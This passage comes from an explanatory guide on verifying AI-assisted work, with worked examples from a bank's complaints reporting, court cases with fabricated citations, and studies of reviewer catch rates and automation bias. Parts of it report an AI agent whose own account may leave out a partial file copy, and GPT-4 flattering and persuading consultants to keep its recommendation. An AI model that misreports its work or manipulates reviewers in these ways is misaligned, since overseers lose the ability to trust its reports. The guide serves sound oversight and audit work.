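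Five rows on the map have become one, and the steps inside that row can change each time the agent runs. One trace of the old workflow was enough until somebody changed a step. Now the bank can learn little about the July pack from a trace of the April pack, so it has to trace each important pack individually.

The records of the systems that the agent used are better evidence of what it did than the agent's own account. That account is more generated text, and it may describe the usual procedure and leave out the partial copy. The file server's log shows which files the agent opened and when. Such logs can run to thousands of entries, but the person tracing the pack can start from the figure for card-fraud complaints and search for the file that supplied it.

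Emett and colleagues also advise organisations to document the route they expect such a system to follow, so that they can detect deviations. If the bank has recorded which folder the agent should read, a simple program can compare this with the file server's log and report that the agent read the other folder. The bank could also deny the agent access to any other folder. The agent would then have stopped at the locked file, and somebody would have had to unlock it.

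The bank should also make the agent save its labels, counts and first draft in separate files that it can't alter afterwards. This takes almost no effort, restores most of the rows that the agent removed from the map, and lets a checker inspect the work done between the transcripts and the finished pack.

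## How can you tell that a step has no independent check?

The bank's map shows who or what did each step, but not which steps went unchecked. Asking what a reviewer did is more useful than asking whether someone reviewed the step, because people at the bank can truthfully name a reviewer for almost every step.

### What to ask about each step

For every row in which an AI tool did the work, ask:

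1. Who checks the output? It should be a person or program other than the one that produced it.
2. What evidence do they compare it with? A transcript needs the recording, and a subject label needs the call.
3. Which version do they check? A check covers the text as it stood at that moment.
4. What kind of error are they looking for? Looking up a case exposes a fabricated one, but only reading it exposes a misrepresented one.
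5. How much time do they have? If a brief cites 60 authorities and each takes ten minutes to read properly, the check takes ten hours. A reviewer who received the brief an hour before the deadline did something else.
6. Can they stop the release?
7. What record would prove these answers?

"The complaints manager reviews it" answers only the first question.

When time is short, the first thing to ask for is a record of the check, because people find it hard to produce one for a check that never took place. Deloitte (2025) told Australia's finance department that its staff had reviewed the AI output in the welfare report. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which had paid for the report, then asked the firm for a publishable statement of "the process undertaken to verify citations and references". This was better than asking for another assurance, because a description of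 the process can reveal a missing check.

A record may prove less than it seems to. Judge Wingate, the federal judge in Mississippi whose restraining order relied on fictitious people, now has his staff print every cited case from the legal database Westlaw and attach it to the final draft (Wingate, 2025). The printouts show that the cases exist and give the judge their text, but they don't show that anyone read them.

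People may also answer with facts about the organisation instead of the output. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) studied the AI rules and guidance of New York's court system and found that institutions without evidence of a tool's reliability fall back on training, checklists and certificates. For example, the courts' technology division approves tools as technologically safe to use, but not as suited to any particular task. Williams also describes Withers v. City of Aberdeen, in which a lawyer filed hallucinations although the law firm had a written policy requiring independent verification. He blames the policy for not specifying how much verification the task needed. That may be part of the reason, but even briefly looking up each citation would presumably have exposed any invented ones.

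### Seven ways a check can be missing

In the cases from earlier sections, a check was missing, or only appeared to exist, in seven ways:

| The gap | What people are likely to tell you | A known case |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | "The tool is very accurate" | Apparently nobody at West Midlands Police looked up the West Ham match |
| An AI edit follows the check | "We checked it last week" | In Louisiana, Claude revised a motion after a law clerk had checked it |
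| The check covers existence but not meaning | "All the sources are real" | The corrected brief in Leiske cited a real case for an idea it did not contain |
| The reviewer sees only the AI output | "I read it carefully" | In Mata, the lawyers' copies of the decisions also came from ChatGPT |
| Each party assumes the other checked | "Their team did the research" | In Lacey, one firm sent research to another and apparently neither checked it |
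| The tool checks itself | "We asked it to double-check" | Purolea apparently used its AI agent both to write procedures and to learn what the rules required |
| The reviewer cannot stop release | "Everything goes through several reviews" | The Mississippi order went out as an unreviewed draft |

A reviewer can confirm that every cited source exists and still miss a wrong citation. According to an email from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations to Deloitte, the welfare report gave the Amato case the citation of an unrelated migration case in three places. Anyone who searched a database for that citation would have found a real judgment, and would have noticed the mistake only by looking at the names of the parties.

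Reading the output can't reveal an omission, and Williams argues that reading the output alone fails to meet a lawyer's duty "even in principle". He mentions a New York judge who considers it a major problem that AI-generated filings ignore binding appellate decisions. Somebody has to repeat the legal research to find a missing decision.

The map's notes on each handoff can show that two parties are each relying on the other to check the material. If the sender called it a rough outline and the receiver took it for finished research, probably nobody has checked it.

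Software that contains AI can still provide an independent check if it compares the output with outside evidence. A tool that looks up each citation in a database of real judgments does this, unlike a chatbot that rereads its own answer. Neals (2025), a federal judge in New Jersey, notes that the tool his clerks use to check citations has AI built into it, and he still instructs them to verify its work.

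Neals wrote because his chambers had made much the same mistake as Wingate's. A law school intern in his chambers had used ChatGPT for research without permission and without telling anyone. Both judges required every draft to pass several levels of review, but in each case an early draft reached the docket without that review. Neals's opinion appeared on 30 June 2025, and he withdrew it only after a defence lawyer wrote on 22 July to point out errors in it.

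In both chambers, a draft could go out without review, however good the reviewers were. Wingate has since added an independent review by a second law clerk before any draft reaches him. That should improve the review, but in his letter he doesn't mention any change to who can put an order on the docket. If a clerk can still docket an order without proof of the second review, an unreviewed draft can go out again.

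### Reliance and non-reliance

COSO's guidance offers a way to decide whether an approval counts as a check. For controls over financial reporting, Emett and colleagues define reliance as management using AI output as part of its evidence that a control is well designed or works. In the earlier accounting example, a manager relies on the AI if they approve journal entries based on its matches alone, but not if they redo all or a sample of the matches and document the review.

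The guidance permits reliance but calls for more evidence to support it. Besides logging the prompt, settings and model version, the company should explain how it chose its samples and resolved exceptions, and keep enough material to show that the control worked. Less evidence may be enough for non-reliance, so companies have a reason to describe their arrangements as non-reliance.

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 matches, 50 of them wrong, and an accountant redoes 50 chosen at random. On average she will find two or three errors, and there's about a 7% chance she will find none. Even if she corrects every error she finds, roughly 47 wrong matches will remain. The company is relying on the tool for the 950 matches she didn't redo, but COSO's wording would still let it call this non-reliance.

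Confidence thresholds can hide a similar gap. Emett and colleagues describe an AI agent that posts a match automatically if its confidence exceeds a tested threshold and no policy exception applies, and sends everything else to a person. That reviewer provides a real check on the matches she receives, but she never sees the wrong matches that the agent posts automatically. The guidance therefore recommends sampling the results after any change to the threshold and periodically redoing reconciliations by hand. It also recommends that different people configure the AI and review its output, because a reviewer with a long queue could otherwise shorten it by lowering the threshold.

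### What an AI edit can do after the check

People often use AI for small final edits, such as shortening a text or tidying its references, and seldom expect these to affect the facts. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how often repeated editing damages a document. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, contains 310 sets of real documents and editing tasks from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

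The method relies on edits that can be undone. In one task, a model splits a charity's accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense. Then, in a fresh session, the model merges those files back together in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original ledger, so the researchers could measure errors without writing a correct answer for each task. For each field, they wrote a program that compares the content of the two versions and ignores harmless differences in format. They tested 19 models on ten such round trips in a row, or 20 edits.

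On average the models lost half of the content, as the programs scored it. The three strongest lost about a quarter:

| Model | Score after 2 edits (out of 100) | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a serious failure within 2 edits | Runs with a serious failure within 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 6.5% | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 13.7% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 13.9% | 55.2% |

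For a late edit, the results after two edits are more relevant than the figure of 25%, because few documents go through 20 AI edits after someone has checked them. Even so, in between 6% and 14% of runs with these models, the first round trip was a serious failure, meaning that it lowered the score by at least 10 points.

Laban and colleagues found that a few such failures caused most of the loss, while many other rounds were nearly perfect. Someone who has watched a tool edit five documents flawlessly may therefore be wrong to trust it with the sixth. The weaker models mainly deleted content, but the strongest ones mainly corrupted it, which is harder to notice because the document still has all its parts. The damage was also greater in longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91 on documents of about 750 words and 60 on those of about 7,500.

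These figures shouldn't be used as error rates for an ordinary office. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the researchers' own follow-up, describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking between steps. It adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification and specialised tools. The researchers did not test a polished commercial product, but they gave four GPT models basic tools for handling files and running code, and scores fell by another 6 points on average. Models are also improving quickly. The November 2024 version of GPT 4o scored 14.7 after 20 edits, while GPT 5.4, from March 2026, scored 71.5, so newer models may well do better.

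The benchmark also leaves out summarising, because nobody can reconstruct a long paper from a short summary. The bank's assistant and Deloitte's summary of the Amato case both involved this kind of edit. The closest evidence is that the models did worse at restructuring a whole document than at making local changes, which suggests that shortening a paper is riskier than correcting its spelling.

A reviewer can find a late edit by comparing the time of the check with the time of the last change. If the change came later, ordinary software can mark every difference between the two versions, and the reviewer can check only those passages. This works well when an AI tool that was supposed to tidy footnotes also altered a sentence. If the tool rewrote everything, the comparison doesn't help, and somebody has to check the new text from the beginning.

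### Why two checks can be little better than one

Organisations often respond to an error by adding a second reviewer. How much this helps depends on whether the second reviewer catches what the first one misses.

Suppose 5% of items are wrong, so that 1,000 items contain 50 errors, and each of two reviewers catches 80% of the errors. The first finds 40 and leaves 10. If the second reviewer's misses are independent of the first's, she finds 8 of those 10, and 2 remain. As a share of all items:

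0.05 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.002, or 0.2%

Now suppose the second reviewer tends to miss the same errors, and misses 70% of those that the first missed:

0.05 × 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.007, or 0.7%

Seven errors now remain instead of two. The first reviewer alone would have left 10, so the organisation has paid for a whole second review that removed only three errors.

Testing each reviewer separately would not reveal that they miss the same errors. Suppose a document has 50 errors and the first reviewer finds 40. If the second reviewer misses 7 of the 10 he missed but only 3 of the 40 he found, she still catches 80% overall, so her score matches an independent reviewer's. To detect the overlap, the organisation has to give both reviewers the same material with known errors and count how many both miss.

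Two reviewers can miss the same errors even if they never talk to each other. If a document contains 50 errors, 40 visible in the text and 10 detectable only from the sources, two careful readers without the sources will find the same 40 and miss the same 10. A third such reader would miss those 10 too. It would be better to give the second reviewer different evidence, even if she reads less carefully than the first.

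Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault defeats several safeguards at once. A chemical tank may have both an alarm and an automatic shut-off to prevent overfilling, but if both depend on the same level gauge, both fail when the gauge sticks. In an AI-assisted workflow, a faulty transcript can likewise mislead everyone who checks a summary against it.

Process safety, the field that tries to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases at industrial plants, has a strict test for independence. In layer of protection analysis, a safeguard counts as an independent protection layer only if it can prevent the accident by itself, works regardless of what started the trouble and whether other layers have failed, and can be audited. Analysts multiply failure probabilities only for safeguards that meet this test. By this standard, two reviewers who read the same transcript count as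 one layer, so the calculation that gave 0.2% doesn't apply to them.

Engineers can often use tests and past failures to estimate how likely a valve is to fail. Offices seldom have similar figures for how likely a reviewer is to miss an error. Williams points out that existing studies of legal AI measure how often particular tools fail, but not how likely someone is to catch the failure. The 80% and 70% here are illustrations, and an organisation that wants real figures will probably have to measure its own reviewers.

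### The gaps at the bank

Suppose the bank's staff give these answers about the complaints figures:

| Step | Who checks it, and how? | What gap remains? |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Transcription | The call centre expects the data team to notice bad transcripts; the data team expects the call centre to send good ones | Each party assumes the other checked |
| 3. Sorting | The data team tested the model before introducing it | Nobody compares this quarter's labels with the calls |
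| 4. Counting | A second analyst recounts the labels | None for the arithmetic, but a recount can't find a wrong label |
| 5 and 6. Drafting and approval | The manager reads the commentary with nothing else open | The reviewer sees only the AI output |
| 7. Shortening | Nobody, because the manager has already approved the commentary | An AI edit follows the check |
| 8. Reporting | The reporting officer compares the return with the spreadsheet | None for copying, but the spreadsheet may be wrong |

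The missing check at step 3 matters most because both the board paper and the regulator's return rely on the labels. Card-fraud complaints fell from 500 to 440. If the vendor updated the model in April and the new version put 60 fraud complaints under "waiting times", that mislabelling would explain the whole fall. The second analyst would still get 440, and the commentary and the return would still match the spreadsheet. The three people checking these would find no error because they all depended on the same labels.

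The bank can settle the question only by checking the calls themselves. Somebody outside the data team could listen to a random sample from both quarters, label each call without seeing the model's label, and then compare the two sets of labels. The sample must cover both quarters because the claim is about a change, and it must include calls that the model put under other subjects because the missing fraud complaints would be there. The bank should do this before it sends either document, and the person doing it needs the authority to hold both back if the labels are wrong.

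The gap at step 7 takes less work to close. The company secretary's office can send the shortened paragraph back to the complaints manager and keep it out of the board pack until she replies. She would need a minute or two to see that "may reflect" has become "because of". Restoring her wording would make the paragraph match the commentary, but the bank would still have no evidence for the link to the app alerts. The manager should either ask somebody to study what the alerts did or delete the explanation.

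## How many errors do human reviewers catch?

Suppose the bank adopts both checks, so somebody outside the data team labels a sample of calls and the complaints manager rereads the shortened paragraph before it goes into the board pack. Both checks are independent, but the people doing them can still miss errors. A check's catch rate is the share of errors it finds. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error but be useless, so Williams pairs the catch rate with a second measure, how often the reviewer accepts correct output.

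Nobody seems to have published figures on how many errors lawyers or auditors catch when they check AI work. The best evidence comes from experiments, mainly on crowdworkers and physicians, in which researchers planted the errors and so knew how many there were.

### What reviewers found when researchers planted errors

In the largest of these experiments, *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) paid 2,784 crowdworkers to do a task that resembles ordinary office checking: reviewing figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Each screen showed a table of greenhouse gas emissions and the AI's figure for one year and one category, and the worker had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had actually written the figures by hand, imitating mistakes that language models had made on the same kind of task.

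The workers caught some kinds of errors much more often than others. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of the figures that were in the table but belonged to a different year or category. They caught 31% of the figures that were wrong only under the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, although those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen.

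The workers reviewed the figures under favourable conditions. They checked one number at a time, with the source on the same screen, and were told to consider whether the number was wrong. They still missed nearly a quarter of the figures taken from the wrong cell, the kind of mistake that could put last year's complaints total into this year's return.

The workers also rejected correct figures. One table required them to know about two ways of measuring emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of them accepted the AI's correct answer. Overall, the nearly 3,000 workers made the right decision about two times in three. That is only moderately better than the 57% a worker would have scored by rejecting all seven scored figures, since four of them were wrong.

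Like crowdworkers, experts have missed many errors. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that rates teaching videos. Experts who checked its ratings caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of errors of two points and 55% of errors of four points. A figure ten times too large may therefore be safer, in a sense, than one 12% too large, because someone is more likely to notice it.

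Physicians did no better with text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors. Their task is probably the closest match to a manager reviewing an AI-written commentary. The physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, which is surprising because a reader can't see what a text leaves out. The likely reason is that physicians know what a safe reply should contain and can notice when something is missing. Purolea's staff could not do the same with their procedures because they had not learned the regulations.

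### What wrong advice does to professional judgment

Reviewers often use an output in their own work, as well as accepting or rejecting it. Some experiments measure the quality of that work instead of counting the errors the reviewers caught.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Physicians offered error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

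Both groups received the same advice in the other three cases. If the whole loss came from the flawed cases, physicians lost about 28 points on each of those cases. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the average also includes people who never looked at the advice.

The trial shows that physicians were still susceptible to flawed AI advice after 20 hours of training. It doesn't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

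MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* describes an experiment that compared management consultants working with and without AI. It reports that generative AI improved performance by as much as 40% on tasks within its capabilities, but that performance dropped by 19 percentage points on average when people used it for a task beyond them. The consultants could not easily tell the two kinds of task apart, since some wrong answers looked credible.

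Radiologists have shown the largest effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale while seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
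|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced group gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the least experienced, but was still wrong more than half the time. This is a concern for organisations that have junior staff check AI output because the task seems routine.

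In other studies, reviewers missed fewer errors. In one mentioned in *Black Box Warning*, clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases and presumably questioned the rest. There is evidently no single human catch rate that the bank could apply to its own manager.

### Why do careful people miss errors?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence or without looking for any. Researchers first described it in aviation, before language models existed. It covers two different failures. A radiologist may see a suspicious shape but defer to the system, or she may look less closely because the system has already given an answer. Better training might help with the first failure, but in the second she has not yet seen anything that would make her doubt the system.

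Fluent text may make both worse. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) concludes that a text's fluency and the way it cites sources strongly affect how people evaluate it and can hide factual errors. That would explain why a footnote reassures readers who never open the source. But *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the link between fluency and automation bias plausible but untested in the studies it reviewed. To test it directly, researchers would have to show people the same errors in fluent and clumsy prose.

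Lawyers describe the same difficulty. Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that misleading summaries and inaccurate interpretations were harder to detect than obvious citation errors. One, who had used the AI tools in two major legal databases, gave the example of asking whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool might describe a split among the state's courts and cite a real case that does not support that description. The interviews don't provide a catch rate, and people can describe only the errors they eventually noticed.

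Anchoring is a separate problem, in which people rely too heavily on the first answer they see. A manager who starts from a draft that credits the app alerts for the fall in complaints will probably think about whether the alerts could have caused it. If she had started from a blank page, she might have asked whether complaints had fallen at all. Beck and colleagues cite research showing that anchoring on AI gets stronger when people have less time to decide.

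The experiment's data on time are less clear. Workers spent about 55 seconds on a figure whether it was right or wrong, and time spent had almost no simple correlation with accuracy. After adjusting for age, attitudes and other differences, people who spent longer missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures. The workers chose their own pace, so the experiment doesn't cover an analyst who has ten minutes for a job that needs two hours.

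Extra work also discourages people from reporting errors. Beck and colleagues required some workers to supply the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These workers rejected slightly fewer figures, both wrong and correct, so they missed more errors but their overall accuracy hardly changed. The same incentive is probably stronger in an office where whoever finds a mistake has to fix it by the end of the day.

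Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference to the number of errors caught. People who had expressed scepticism about AI at least a week earlier caught more errors than enthusiasts did. The researchers did not assign these attitudes, so something else about the sceptics may explain the result.

### What happens when a reviewer argues with the tool

A reviewer who doubts an answer may ask the tool to justify it. Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues studied what happened when 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants did this with GPT-4. The consultants analysed a fictitious company's clothing brands to recommend one for investment, and the researchers logged all 4,339 of their prompts.

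Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that when a consultant questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 defended it with more statistics and information. If the consultant persisted, the model apologised, flattered and promised transparency, but kept the same conclusion. Further questions produced a wider range of arguments and more attempts at rapport. A consultant could easily become more confident in the recommendation without having seen any new evidence for it.

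The commentator Stephen Downes objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the business problem may not have had a correct answer, in which case a model that stuck to its recommendation was not necessarily defending an error. Both objections are fair, and newer models may concede more readily. Even then, questioning the model would not check its answer, because a model that gives in to every challenge is no more informative than one that never does. The study examines how a model responds to doubt, not how often people then accept something false.

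### Does a more accurate tool make its reviewers worse?

In visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. People who seldom find anything probably stop looking sooner and need stronger evidence before they raise an alarm.

If the same happens with text, a more accurate AI tool will lower its reviewers' catch rate. A reviewer who has checked 300 correct labels in a row may look at the next one much less carefully than a reviewer who finds an error on every page. No published experiment appears to have tested this by giving reviewers AI-written text with the same kinds of error at different frequencies.

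The existing experiments may therefore overstate the share of errors that reviewers would catch in an office. Researchers plant many errors so that they have enough to measure. A good classification tool might get 3% of items wrong, but more than half of the scored figures in the crowdworkers' experiment were wrong, as were half of the flawed group's recommendations in Pakistan and about a quarter of the *EduPanel* ratings.

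Beck and colleagues showed some workers three correct figures first and others three wrong ones, and both groups did equally well afterwards. This is some evidence that reviewers don't relax immediately. But three figures are a very short run, and Beck and colleagues cite another study in which people relied on a system more when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses.

When errors are rare, a larger share of the reviewer's objections will also be mistaken, even if she stays just as alert. Suppose she catches 44% of errors and wrongly objects to 10% of correct items, as the teaching experts did. Among 1,000 labels of which 30 are wrong, she will correctly flag about 13 and wrongly flag 97, so nearly nine out of ten of her objections will be mistaken. After a few weeks, she may reasonably start to distrust her own objections.

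A falling catch rate does not necessarily mean that more errors get through. The number left is the number of errors the tool makes multiplied by the share that the reviewer misses. With invented figures for 1,000 items:

| Tool | Errors made | Catch rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Somewhat better version | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| Much better version | 10 | 30% | 7 |

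The somewhat better version makes half as many errors, but the reviewer misses 50% of them instead of 20%, so more errors get past her. With the much better version, fewer errors get past her, although she catches less than a third of them. Any tool that makes fewer than 20 errors leaves fewer than the old version did after review, even if nobody reviews the tool's work.

A low catch rate is a reason to measure the reviewers again after an upgrade, especially a modest one, but not a reason to prefer a worse tool. A bank that kept using the earlier 80% catch rate would estimate that reviewers miss 10 of the somewhat better version's errors, when they actually miss 25.

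### Review outside the laboratory

Scientific peer review is a natural place to look for missed errors because several experts read each paper. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (Cao, 2026) cites a field report on 300 papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. At least 50 contained fabricated citations that three to five expert reviewers per paper had missed.

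This excludes fabrications that reviewers did find, so it isn't a catch rate. But it suggests that adding reviewers helped little. If each of four reviewers had an independent 50% chance of noticing a fabricated citation, all four would miss it only about 6% of the time. It is more likely that nobody looked the citation up in most of these cases. Cao points out that reviewers could in principle verify every reference, but not at the volume they have to handle. Reviewers must also judge other things, such as whether the method works, and each may assume that someone else is responsible for the references.

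A second reviewer can create false confidence. Organisations often treat agreement between two people as a sign of quality, but Beck and colleagues warn that this can overstate quality when both have seen the same AI suggestion. The suggestion pulls them towards the same answer. If the bank wants a second opinion on its labels, it should hide both the model's answer and the first reviewer's from the second reviewer. This takes little effort and makes the two reviewers less likely to miss the same errors.

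A large volume of work can also wear reviewers out. The volunteers behind cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, pay rewards for reports of security flaws. Cao reports that AI-generated submissions made up about 20% of the reports in 2025, while the share of all reports that were valid fell to roughly 5%, so reviewers had to read about 19 invalid reports for each valid one. The lead maintainer considered dropping the rewards. The reports identified as AI-generated can't be the whole explanation. Even if all of them were invalid, so were about 75 of the other 80 in every hundred, though some of those may have involved AI that nobody recognised.

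The clinical trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* gives some reason for optimism. It compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with those of physicians who didn't. A classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. They call this compelling evidence that the physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments.

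That conclusion is too strong. If the chatbot mostly agreed with competent physicians, the notes would look similar whether or not anyone had copied it. Nobody planted errors, so the trial can't show whether physicians would have caught them. But these physicians had the patient in front of them, while those in the Pakistani trial had only a written case. Professionals may be harder to mislead when they have a direct source of information, which organisations can often provide.

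### What helps reviewers?

Physicians using ChatGPT performed better in a randomised trial when they also saw information about its reliability. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes how 72 physicians were given six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard tests, and a traffic light and numerical score for each recommendation, with the scores supplied by three other AI models. This group performed 7.6 percentage points better than the physicians who saw only the recommendations.

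The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The physicians received the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it is unclear which one helped. The traffic light probably did more, because it showed which cases deserved a second look, whereas the accuracy figure was the same for every case. But a reviewer who learns to trust the light may stop checking the green cases, including those where the other models made the same mistake.

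Reviewers are often advised, with good reason, to form a view before seeing the AI's answer, since they can't anchor on an answer they haven't seen. The evidence for this here is indirect. The experts in *EduPanel* had their own ratings and seldom changed them, revising 21% when the AI's rating was wrong and 17% when it was right. The researchers conclude that noticing an error does not always lead to a revision. But an expert whose own rating was sound had no reason to revise it just because the AI was wrong, so the 21% may partly reflect ratings that were already sound.

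At the bank, whoever checks the labels should therefore decide what a call is about before opening the model's answer. This takes no extra time if the checker has to listen to the call anyway. A long commentary is harder to check this way, but the manager could use the spreadsheet to list the two or three things she expects it to report before she reads the draft. She would then have a chance of noticing an omission.

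Many errors can be caught only by checking against the source, but the crowdworkers had the source in view and still missed a lot. A reviewer can make better use of the source if she also understands the rules for reading it. In the emissions task, expertise would probably have helped most with the errors that workers caught only 31% of the time. Similarly, only someone who knows a bank's definitions can say whether a call about a disputed card payment counts as fraud.

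Walsh also passes on advice to check facts outside the chat window and to ask the model for neutral answers instead of confident ones. The consultants' study tested neither measure. Checking facts outside the chat is still sound, because it brings in independent evidence. Asking for neutral answers may make them less persuasive, but the reviewer still has the same facts to check.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

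An organisation can measure its own reviewers' catch rate the way these researchers did. Suppose the bank's data team takes a batch of labels, changes 20 correct ones to wrong ones, keeps a list of the changes, and gives the batch to a reviewer who checks the labels against the calls. If she finds 15 of the 20, her estimated catch rate is 75%.

The same test gives an estimate of the real errors she has missed. Suppose she also finds 30 labels that the model itself got wrong. If she catches real errors at the same rate as planted ones, the batch contained about 40:

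30 ÷ 0.75 = 40

About 10 real errors therefore remain. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 90%, which would leave 30 real errors at the low end and three at the high end. The bank could narrow the range by combining results from several quarters, provided that neither the tool nor the reviewers had changed much.

The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. If the emissions experiment had included only spelling errors, its catch rate would have been 82%, and it would not have shown that workers missed most violations of the rules. The bank should base its planted errors on mistakes it has already found in its own work, and include some omissions. It should also plant only a few at a time, because a batch full of errors may produce a higher catch rate than the reviewer achieves in ordinary work, where errors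 are rarer.

Telling the reviewer afterwards which errors she missed might also improve her work, by showing her what to look for and reminding her that errors exist. The bank could test this by comparing her results before and after the feedback. It should tell her in advance that such tests take place, or she may take them as a trap. The data team should plant the errors only in a copy that nobody can send to the board or the regulator.

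## Can software or a second AI model do the checking?

The bank could test a program with the same planted errors it gives its reviewers. A program doesn't get tired, and it can check every label or citation instead of a sample. Whether it finds the errors depends mostly on what it compares the labels or citations with.

Software that follows fixed rules can look up whether a case exists, search a source for a quotation or add up a column of figures. A language model can read a source and judge whether it supports a claim, but that judgment is itself an AI output and may be wrong. People sometimes ask a model to reread its own work, which is quick but isn't an independent check.

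| Kind of check | Errors it can find | Errors it will miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | A nonexistent case, an altered quotation, a wrong total | A real source cited for something it doesn't say; an omission, unless someone has listed what must appear |
| Model comparing a claim with its source | Many misrepresentations, as well as the errors above | Errors in the source itself, and misunderstandings that it shares with the model that wrote the claim |
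| Model rereading its own work | Slips and contradictions | Mistakes that it makes consistently |

### What can go wrong with a simple lookup?

A citation lookup can miss genuine cases if the database is incomplete. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested AI citation checkers on material that included 132 genuine citations for which a lookup in CourtListener, a free database of US judgments, returned nothing. A rule that treats every missing case as fabricated would wrongly reject all 132. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as false, while GPT-5 flagged 25% because it more often looked elsewhere before deciding.

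Databases can also contain fake cases. The judge in Mata attached one of the invented decisions to his ruling, and Westlaw and Lexis, the two big commercial databases, at first included its full text, with links to other fake cases. They fixed this within days, according to UNC Law Library, but both have occasionally linked a fake case to a real one with the same citation. A lookup should therefore compare the parties' names as well as the citation. This would have caught the error in Deloitte's welfare report, which cited a migration case as Amato.

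Searching for quotations can also produce false alarms. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) used a program to search financial filings for passages that AI tools had cited. The program at first searched converted copies of the filings, and the conversion caused 20% of the apparent failures.

Even a perfect lookup would pass a real case cited for the wrong point, like Perconti in Leiske. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluations should test whether an authority supports the particular claim, given the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the case.

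### How well do models check citations?

Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers could have used ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 AI-written statements of what real cases had decided. The models being tested could take up to 30 steps per excerpt to search a legal database and the web.

| System | Planted errors it found | Flags that were correct |
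|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search | 58% | 37% |
| GPT-5 with search | 84% | 41% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8, with search | 63% | 76% |

With search, GPT-5 found 95% of altered quotations, 83% of misrepresentations and 53% of wrong page numbers. Page numbers were hard partly because free databases often lack them. The misrepresentation result is the most useful, since a fixed rule would find no misrepresentations, but it may overstate the model's ability. Of the 300 AI-written statements, 258 were wrong, so a model that objected to nearly all of them would have done well.

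About six in ten of GPT-5's flags were mistaken, and the proportion would probably be higher in a careful firm's briefs, which contain fewer errors. A few of the flags counted as mistaken may have been justified, because the checkers also found more than ten typing errors by the original lawyers. A firm able to investigate false alarms might still prefer GPT-5 to Claude Code, which raised far fewer of them but missed more than a third of the errors. Both models predate autumn 2026, so newer ones may do better.

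A checker that raises no objection to a citation may not have checked it. When researchers tested GPT-5 as a checker, it used up its 30 steps on 29.5% of the excerpts. The typical excerpt had only two citations, while the longest brief they collected had more than 1,000. Of the misses they analysed, 37% happened because GPT-5 ran out of steps, and another 31% came from failures such as stopping early. A firm should make its checker report every citation as confirmed, doubtful or unchecked, and have an ordinary program compare that report with the brief's table of authorities.

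### How often are legal research tools wrong?

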